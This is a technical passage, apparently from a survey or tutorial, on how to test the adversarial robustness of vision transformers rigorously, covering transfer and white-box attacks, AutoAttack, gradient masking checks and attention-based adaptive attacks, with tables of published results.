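Uesato and colleagues have a name for the gap between the two figures. They define the adversarial risk of a model as its average loss when each image undergoes the worst change within the budget, and compare this with the average loss under a particular attack. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then

obscurity to attack A = R_A(ε) − R(ε)

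R is usually unknown, so the obscurity is too, but any stronger attack B gives a lower bound on the obscurity, R_A − R_B. The obscurity is about 88 points for ViT-L/16 and the examples from BiT-R50x1.

A defence has high obscurity to a transfer attack when its weak points differ enough from the surrogate's. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a model with no robustness at all can score anything from zero to its clean accuracy, depending on how similar the surrogate is. They measured the gap for five defences:

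| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the original style of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | Under 10% | Over 65 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Under 1% | Over 35 points |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
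| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | Under 47% | Over 0 points |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image more typical of the training data before classifying it. Tests of the first four defences in the style of the original evaluations used surrogate models, usually the same classifier without the defence.

Adversarial training was tested with white-box attacks from the start, and Uesato and colleagues found almost no gap when they tested it with SPSA, a gradient-free attack. SPSA left 51% accuracy where PGD had left 47%, and it succeeded on only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. They rightly call this "far from conclusive", because two attacks can miss the same examples. But finding so little with a different kind of search makes the upper bound on robustness more believable.

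One suggested check for any robustness test is whether its attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The transfer test on ViT-L/16 fails this check. White-box attacks found adversarial examples for essentially every image, and the transfer test missed most of them.

### How transfer can rank two models in the wrong order

A loose bound can mislead a comparison between models if it is looser for one than for another, as this invented example shows. Models A and B both classify the same 100 images correctly. In both models, the first image is misclassified once its loss rises by 0.1, the second at 0.2, and so on up to 10 for the last. Both losses are exactly linear and no pixel needs clipping, so the white-box sign step is the best possible attack and gives the true robust accuracy. The budget is 4/255, and for simplicity ‖g‖₁ and a are the same for every image within each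 model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖₁, per grey level | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| White-box rise in loss | 10 | 6 |
| True robust accuracy | 0% | 40% |
| Agreement a with the surrogate | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Rise in loss under transfer | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy on transferred examples | 90% | 70% |

A scores 20 points higher than B on the transfer test, although A has no robustness and B has some. B does worse because its gradient is more similar to the surrogate's, as might happen if B and the surrogate were both CNNs and A were a transformer. If the tester switched to a surrogate that resembled A, swapping the two values of a, A would score 50% and B 94%. The test would then rank the models correctly, but only because of the choice of surrogate.

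Strictly, white-box results don't prove a ranking either, since they also give only upper bounds on robustness. To prove that model B is more robust than model A, a tester would need a lower bound for B that is higher than an upper bound for A. Ordinary vision transformers have no usable certificates to provide that lower bound, so a white-box ranking depends on the attack being close to the best possible on both models. A tester can check that assumption by running longer and different attacks on each model, but in a transfer attack, a longer search on the surrogate doesn't make the surrogate more like the target.

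## Running a white-box test on a vision transformer

A white-box test gives a tight bound on robustness only if the attack searches well, so the tester spends most of the effort choosing the attack's settings. The tester sets a perturbation budget, picks the images and a loss, runs PGD from several starting points and then runs AutoAttack. The same procedure works for transformers and CNNs, although attention layers can make the gradients less useful to the attack.

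### Budget and images

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested most of their CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an ImageNet model at 4/255. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, uses the same budgets. These budgets suit adversarially trained models, but an ordinary vision transformer usually has no robust accuracy left at 4/255, so it also needs to be tested at smaller budgets.

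The budget also has to match the scale of the model's input pixels. Many ViTs take values from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 8/255 on the wider scale, so a tester who leaves it at 4/255 attacks with half the intended budget.

ImageNet tests commonly use 1,000 images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so a gap of one or two points between models means little. Shao and colleagues include images that the model misclassified before the attack, while Mahmood and colleagues leave them out. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy makes the two sets of results comparable. For example, a model with 77.6% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy still correctly classifies about 62% of the images it got right before the attack.

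### The loss

The default loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so a very confident model may leave the attack with almost no gradient to follow. Suppose a model's scores for three classes are 12, 9 and 4, and the first class is correct. The softmax gives p = 0.95. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes no prediction, but 1 − p falls to about 10⁻¹³, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so the correct class's score contributes nothing to the gradient.

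Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the same attack far more effective. They proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which such scaling cannot affect:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, DLR is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 4) = −0.375, and multiplying all the scores by 10 does not change it. DLR becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

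Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under the same attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. An older loss that uses only DLR's numerator did nearly as well on average, at 49.5%, but was up to 21 points worse on individual models. It makes sense to run the attack with both cross-entropy and DLR, as AutoAttack does, and count an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after both attacks.

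### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and clips it to the valid pixel range. For a pixel value of 100, a budget of 4/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps might go like this:

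| Step | Sign of the gradient | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | +1 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | +1 | 106 | 104 |
| 4 | −1 | 102 | 102 |

In the last step, the gradient for this pixel has changed sign because other pixels have changed, so PGD moves the pixel back. FGSM would have left it at 104.

The number of steps times the step size is the furthest that PGD can move a pixel value. If this is less than the budget, the attack cannot use all of what it is allowed. Published settings vary a lot:

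| Test | Budget | Steps and step size | Furthest movement, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 1/255 | 8 steps of 0.125/255 | 1.0 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.062 | 20 steps of 0.0031 | 1.0 |
| *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) | 4/255 | 100 steps of 1/255 | 25 |
| *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) | 0.1 | 5 steps of 2/255 | 0.39 |

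A multiple of 1.0 leaves no slack, because a value that starts at its original level and takes even one step the wrong way can no longer reach the limit. The attack in the last row is much weaker than its budget suggests. It starts from a random point, which helps a few values reach the limit. But if the start is uniformly random and every step goes in the harmful direction, a value still ends up only about 9 grey levels that way on average, out of the 25.5 allowed. (A separate test in the same paper uses 100 steps.)

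A random start also lets the tester repeat the attack and keep the best result for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a few handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far from each other but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients would not find much better adversarial examples than PGD.

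The conjecture held up well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy fell only from the reported 47.0% to 44.0% when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack. It held up poorly for some other defences, including one whose robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Both tests predate the vision transformer, and neither shows how many restarts a ViT needs.

More steps don't necessarily make PGD stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss often levels off after a few iterations, below the value a better search can reach. Shao and colleagues plotted the loss against the number of PGD steps for ViT-S/16, a small ViT, and for a ResNet. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value, and they concluded that its better robustness wasn't due to insufficient optimisation of the attack. But a flat curve shows only that more steps of the same kind won't help. In their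 own results, AutoAttack fooled the ViT on many images on which 40 steps of PGD had failed.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester chooses only the norm and the budget. Croce and Hein designed it this way because even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines were getting misleading results.

| Attack | What it looks for | What it uses | Effort per image |
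|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | Gradients | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Nine specific wrong classes, one at a time | Gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class | Class scores only | 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This lets it explore the range before refining its best result. The targeted version aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image,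 which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one as flat, calculates the nearest point on it, and moves there while staying close to the original image. After crossing the boundary, it steps back toward the original and looks for a closer crossing. Croce and Hein (2019) proved in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that multiplying the class scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's output, so the attack avoids the problem that very confident models cause for cross-entropy.

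*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting their colour values up or down by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε from the original, and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

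AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch gradient masking, which can make its other three attacks fail. Square Attack only compares the model's output scores, so bad gradients don't affect it. But it may be a weaker check on a vision transformer than on a CNN. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares for its perturbations partly because convolutional filters are sensitive to them, and that reasoning doesn't directly apply to a model that divides the image into patches.

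The four attacks fail on different models. Besides the model from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 defences by Atzmon and co-authors (2019), Pang and co-authors (2020) and Xiao and co-authors (2020), with these robust accuracies:

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
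| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB found no adversarial examples on the Xiao model, where Square Attack was the most effective. APGD with cross-entropy found very few on the Pang model, where two other attacks succeeded on every image. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported for 48, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13. On this evidence, PGD with cross-entropy alone is not a thorough test of a ViT.

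Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count up to 7,566 forward and backward passes for AutoAttack, compared with 80 for one 40-step PGD run. A tester can avoid most of this computation by running PGD first and using AutoAttack only on the images the model still classifies correctly. If there are none, the robust accuracy at that perturbation budget is 0% and AutoAttack isn't needed.

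Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built other attack sets automatically by repeatedly adding the attack that fooled the most additional images per step of computation. They applied these sets without tuning to 45 leading defences on RobustBench and lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

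### Results at 8 and 16 grey levels

Mahmood and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 images, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet. Besides FGSM, PGD and APGD, they used MIM, which adds momentum to PGD, and C&W, which looks for a small change that closes the gap between class scores. The sixth attack, BPDA, replaces steps that have no useful derivative with differentiable approximations. Some of the robust accuracies were:

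| Model | Dataset | FGSM | PGD | C&W | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | ImageNet | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
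| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every transformer and CNN in the study scored 0% under both C&W and APGD. BPDA was much weaker, and ViT-L/16 still scored 28.7% against it on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ViT has none of the non-differentiable steps that BPDA is designed to replace, so BPDA was probably weak because of its settings.

In a test using only FGSM, BiT-M-R101x3, a large CNN, would have looked by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model. It still classified 85.2% of its images correctly under FGSM, but none under PGD with the same budget. For this model, the gradient at the original image was evidently a poor guide to the loss farther away. The high FGSM score also didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, where the same architecture classified only 1.2% correctly, the lowest of the eight models.

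Every model scored zero, so none of them can withstand changes of this size. Because they all failed, these scores can't be used to determine which model would withstand the largest budget.

### Results at one grey level and below

Shao and colleagues used much smaller budgets on ImageNet, from 0.001 to 0.01, or about 0.26 to 2.6 grey levels. The final version of their study, from 2022, gives these robust accuracies under 40-step PGD and AutoAttack (AA):

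| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AA, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AA, 0.003 | AA, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 23.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S/4 | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 12.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 (a CNN) | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

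At a perturbation size of 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet50-32x4d kept 13.2%, although both had the same clean accuracy. The gap shrank to about 6 points at 0.003 and was gone by 0.01. One grey level is about 0.0039, and ViT-S/16 scored 6.0% at 0.003 and 0.5% at 0.005, so most of its advantage appears only with changes too small for an 8-bit image file to store.

The choice of attack also changed the ranking. Under PGD at 0.001, Swin-S/4 looked clearly more robust than ResNet50-32x4d, with 40.0% against 28.2%. Under AutoAttack it was less robust, with 7.9% against 13.2%. PGD had missed adversarial examples for about a third of all the test images on Swin, and for about half that share on the ResNet. (The PGD figures for ConvNeXt-S are best ignored, because the paper gives both 42.4% and 15.9% for the same attack at 0.001.)

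These models differ in training as well as architecture. ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% under AutoAttack at 0.001, but a version trained differently kept 59.8%, so a fair comparison of architectures needs matched training.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested perturbations of one grey level, using FGSM and eight-step PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. Among models pretrained on a set about ten times larger, ResNets did better under FGSM and ViTs under PGD. They suggest that a single gradient step is more effective against a ViT because its first layer processes a whole patch at once, which coordinates the step over a larger area. This disadvantage disappears with several steps.

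Their PGD results probably make the models look more robust than they are. The step size was so small that the attack could reach the perturbation limit only if every step went in the same direction, and they didn't run AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues ran PGD for five times as long, and ViT-L/16 still had 9.9% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.005. AutoAttack reduced that to 1.0%.

### Why the headlines disagree, and what to report

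Mahmood and colleagues found no white-box advantage for transformers and Shao and colleagues found one, but they can both be right because they tested different budgets. Mahmood's ImageNet budget is more than six times Shao's largest budget, at which every model's accuracy was already at or near zero.

A curve of robust accuracy against budget avoids this confusion. It starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Curves for different models can cross. Swin-S/4 starts about 4 points above ViT-S/16 but is 40 points below it at a budget of 0.001. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of specially defended models also change with the budget. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard budget, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under the L-infinity norm.

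One way to draw the curve is to repeat the test at each budget. For an ordinary ViT on ImageNet, budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would cover the range from substantial robustness to none. The other way is to use an attack such as FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change to each image. If the smallest changes it finds for five images are 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 3 and 7 grey levels, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of one grey level and 20% at four. A single run gives the whole curve, though every point on it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

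### Attack suites in use in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it carefully, running all four of its attacks at several L-infinity budgets on 1,024 validation images.

Results reported as AutoAttack don't always come from the full test. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, but runs only the two APGD attacks to save computation, which leaves out Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that doesn't use gradients. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* runs both kinds of APGD for 10 steps instead of AutoAttack's 100.

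The perturbation budget also needs attention because it affects which results can be compared. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, use AutoAttack to track robustness during training, with a budget of 0.03 for a small image classifier and 0.001 for a language model. Their results show how each model's robustness changes over time, but can't be used to compare the two models.

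Scionis and colleagues want to replace AutoAttack's fixed suite with a combination of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and let the tester decide how much computation to use. Under the L-infinity norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the attacks. It also produces the full curve of accuracy against perturbation size, which makes it attractive for comparing vision transformers, but AutoAttack is still easier to use when comparing a new result with published ones.

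## Checking whether the white-box attack itself has failed

When a model's accuracy stays high under a white-box attack, either the model is robust or the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to those examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers.

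"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can make gradient-based attacks fail. Some defences contain a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Some make random changes, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Others run such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes before it reaches the pixels. An ordinary vision transformer has many softmaxes, so the main risks are numerical instability and very small gradients.

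Gradient masking also occurs in models without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from blank ones on scanned ballots. PGD and APGD could not bring the accuracy of their three CNNs to zero, even with no limit on the perturbation, because the computed gradients had rounded to zero. They solved the problem with a version of the DLR loss, which they had to adapt because DLR uses the third-highest class score and a ballot bubble has only two classes. They also trained two vision transformers but report this failure only for the CNNs.

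### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly:

| Warning sign | Why it should not occur |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one | The multi-step attack could take the same step and then improve on it |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
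| An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Random sampling is a far less efficient search |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did |

The unlimited attack is the easiest of these to run. Carlini and colleagues point out that it only needs a budget of half the pixel range, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. The model has to give all these grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy at that budget can be at most 10% on a balanced set with ten classes. Random sampling takes much more computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest drawing a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images, which takes more computation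 than running AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied most of these checks to CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Four of the models had these robust accuracies, at a budget of 8/255 unless the column gives another:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples, 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
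| On FGSM examples, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The first model shows no signs of masking. The second masks the gradient at the original image, which is the only gradient FGSM uses. When the budget doubled, its accuracy under FGSM rose to 88.5%, higher than its 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images. Running PGD would have revealed the masking immediately.

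The last two rows are published defences, and PGD badly overestimated the robustness of both. The failure is easy to detect for Adversarial Interpolation, because doubling the budget hardly changes the accuracy and unlimited PGD still fails on 4% of images. It is harder to detect for Feature Scatter, because PGD beats FGSM, unlimited PGD reduces accuracy to zero, and SPSA, the gradient-free attack, beats PGD by only half a point. The accuracies change in steps of half a point or more, which suggests that Gomes used 200 images or fewer, so a lead that small could easily be chance.

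A near-tie with SPSA is still suspicious, because SPSA is usually the weaker attack. On the other nine published defences that Gomes tested, it left accuracy between 2.5 and 12.5 points higher than PGD did. A tester who waits for the black-box attack to beat PGD will therefore miss some cases of masking. Gomes calls the signs crude because most of them are only yes-or-no checks, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

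### Transferred examples as a check

Testing the target model on transferred examples is one way to look for the second sign. If PGD fails on an image, but an example made on a surrogate with the same budget fools the target, then the target isn't robust on that image and PGD missed an adversarial example. Masked gradients are a likely explanation, though PGD may also have had too few steps or an unsuitable loss.

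If no transferred example succeeds, that doesn't show that the white-box attack worked properly. The white-box attack may have found everything there was to find, or the surrogate may have been too different from the target for its examples to transfer.

The tester has to compare the attacks image by image, because overall success rates can hide the white-box attack's failures. Suppose PGD fools a model on 60 of 100 images, and transferred examples fool it on 20, including five that PGD missed. The model's robust accuracy is then at most 35%, rather than the 40% that PGD alone would suggest. The tester should find out what those five images have in common and rerun PGD on them with other losses and starting points.

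Shao and colleagues used transfer attacks as a "sanity check" for masked gradients in vision transformers. They made the examples with FGSM, since one-step examples often transfer better, and found that examples from CNNs rarely fooled ViTs. This is weak evidence against masking, because transfer from CNNs to ViTs is commonly low whether or not the ViT's gradients are masked.

Their own PGD and AutoAttack results for ViT-S/16 show how little it was worth. At a budget of 0.003, PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 18% of the test images. The low transfer rates gave no hint of this. (Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so the gap may reflect a weak version of PGD more than useless gradients.)

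A surrogate close to the target makes the check more sensitive. Carlini and colleagues suggest a model with the same training data and as similar a design as possible. They also suggest an adversarially trained model. For a ViT, the obvious choice is another ViT, and Shao and colleagues found that examples transferred well among their three sizes of ViT.

### Why PGD neglects attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found a weakness in white-box attacks that is specific to transformers. A self-attention layer multiplies a table of attention weights A by the value vectors V. By the product rule, a small change in the image changes the layer's output by

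(change in A) · V + A · (change in V)

An attack can therefore work through the attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the output, or through the values, which set what each token contributes. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values 10 and 0, so its output is 9. Suppose also that a small change to the image can either raise the first value by 1, which changes the output by 0.9, or move 0.01 of weight to the second token, which changes it by only 0.1. An attack that follows the gradient will change the value, even though moving all the weight to the second token would reduce the output from 9 to 0.

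The weights respond so little because of the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token's weight is 0.67, and it changes by about 0.22 per unit of change in its score. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the weight is 0.99995 and the rate is about 0.00005. The gradient is correct in both cases, but in the second it is nearly zero and doesn't show that the weight would drop sharply if the top score fell far enough.

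Lovisotto and colleagues measured both terms on a natural image. In the ViT and DeiT layers they list, the median ratio of the weight term to the value term was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the values typically had 15 to 37 times as much influence on the gradient. They put the factor at about 20. PGD uses only the sign of the total, and a term that small will rarely change the sign. The attack ends up treating the attention weights almost as constants. (Some transfer attacks drop the attention gradients on purpose.)

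One image is weak evidence for the exact factor, but separate evidence suggests that an attacker could change the weights a lot. In a simplified attention layer, Lovisotto and colleagues calculated how much they had to change one token for at least 95% of all queries to place 99% of their attention on it. The required change shrank as the query and key matrices got larger. Training makes these matrices much larger. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of their product, which is the most it can stretch a vector, rose from 0.80 to 60.96 during training.

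### Attention-Fool

Their remedy, Attention-Fool, is an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned around the particular model or defence under test. It adds a term to the loss that acts on the attention scores before the softmax, B = QKᵀ/√d. If i is the token the attacker controls and there are n queries, the term for one attention head is

L = (1/n) · Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ

Raising L increases every query's attention to token i. The gradient of a dot product with respect to the key is the query, so it doesn't shrink when the softmax saturates. A second version raises only the score between token i and the class token's query, since the model classifies the image from the class token.

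The attack combines the terms from all heads and layers as log Σ exp(L), a smooth version of the maximum. This favours fooling one head thoroughly over affecting all of them slightly. For example, three heads with terms of 2, 2 and 2 have a higher average than three heads with 5, 0 and 0 (2 versus 1.7), but a lower smooth maximum (3.1 versus 5.0).

Lovisotto and colleagues tested this with adversarial patches, a different kind of attack from the small changes spread over an entire image. The attacker may set the pixels of one 16 by 16 square to any value and must leave the rest alone. The square sat in the top left corner and covered exactly one token, or 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. They ran PGD for 250 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attention loss here is the class-token version:

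| Model | Clean | Random search | PGD | PGD, attention loss | PGD, momentum | PGD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 65.9% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

On the 384-pixel ViT-B, ordinary PGD overstated robustness by at least 29 points. The random search column shows that this black-box attack, which uses no gradients, did far worse than white-box PGD on every model, so a tester comparing the two might never have suspected the error.

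Attention accounts for only part of the error, however. Momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps and is not specific to transformers, improved the attack on ViT-B about as much as the attention loss did, and it improved the attack on DeiT-B far more. Ordinary PGD was evidently a poor optimiser for this problem. A tester should try general fixes such as momentum first, then measure how much an attention loss adds.

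### Adaptive attacks in 2026

A patch can hold any pixel values, so it wasn't obvious that the same idea would help with small changes spread over the whole image. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tried this on detection transformers, which locate and label objects in a picture. Their main target was DETR, which extracts features with a CNN and passes them to a transformer. They ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 with a loss that doesn't use the detector's output. The loss pushes the attention scores of tokens on detected objects towards a corrupted pattern, such as equal attention to everything.

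Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on the attention scores before the softmax lowered DETR's mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 42.1 to 0.97. The best earlier attack, AFOG, targets the detection loss and lowered the score to 4.1 with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted the attention weights after the softmax instead, the score fell only to 7.96. This supports Lovisotto and colleagues' account of where the gradient is lost.

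The other detectors all use sparser attention, and the advantage over AFOG was smaller on some of them. On one with a billion parameters, the scores were 11.56 and 12.2, and on one with a ConvNeXt backbone, AFOG was very slightly better. These results don't show how much an attention loss would add to a whole-image attack on a ViT classifier.

Building more knowledge of a defence into an attack can also make the attack worse. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes GTM, a defence against visual prompt injection, in which an altered image manipulates a model's behaviour. GTM finds and masks suspicious image tokens. One of the adaptive attacks included the complete defence in every gradient step. It never succeeded, because the gradient through the masking step conflicted with the gradient towards the attacker's goal and made the optimisation unstable. As a group, the adaptive strategies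 still had a higher success rate than the non-adaptive attack. The best-informed attack therefore failed because of its optimisation, and its failure shouldn't count as evidence for the defence.

### Very large attention scores

Jain and Dutta attribute weak attacks on vision transformers to floating-point underflow, in which a computer stores a very small number as zero. They measured the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores in an ordinary ViT-B/16, and their plots extend to about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the last. With a gap of 200, the second token's weight is exp(−200) times the first token's, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the weight and the gradient through it both become zero.

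Underflow can't be the whole explanation. Exact arithmetic would give a gradient of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which is still negligible next to the gradient through the values. Rounding to zero is harmful at the model's output because the tiny factor multiplies the entire gradient, whose signs PGD could still have used. In an attention layer, the tiny term is only added to a much larger one. The more basic problem is probably the saturated softmax that Lovisotto and colleagues describe, which higher-precision arithmetic would not fix.

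Jain and Dutta address both problems by multiplying the attention scores by a factor λ below 1 before the softmax. With λ = 0.01, a gap of 200 between two tokens' scores becomes a gap of 2, and the two tokens would split the attention 0.88 to 0.12, which gives a useful gradient. Their Adaptive Attention Scaling method automatically searches for the factors, one for each block, that most change the model's internal features.

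They tested it on adversarially trained ViT-B/16 models at 8/255. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 61.10% to 58.01% on CIFAR-10, from 30.01% to 27.02% on CIFAR-100, and from 29.75% to 26.12% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Running ordinary PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap on CIFAR-10.

### Which model the 58.01% belongs to

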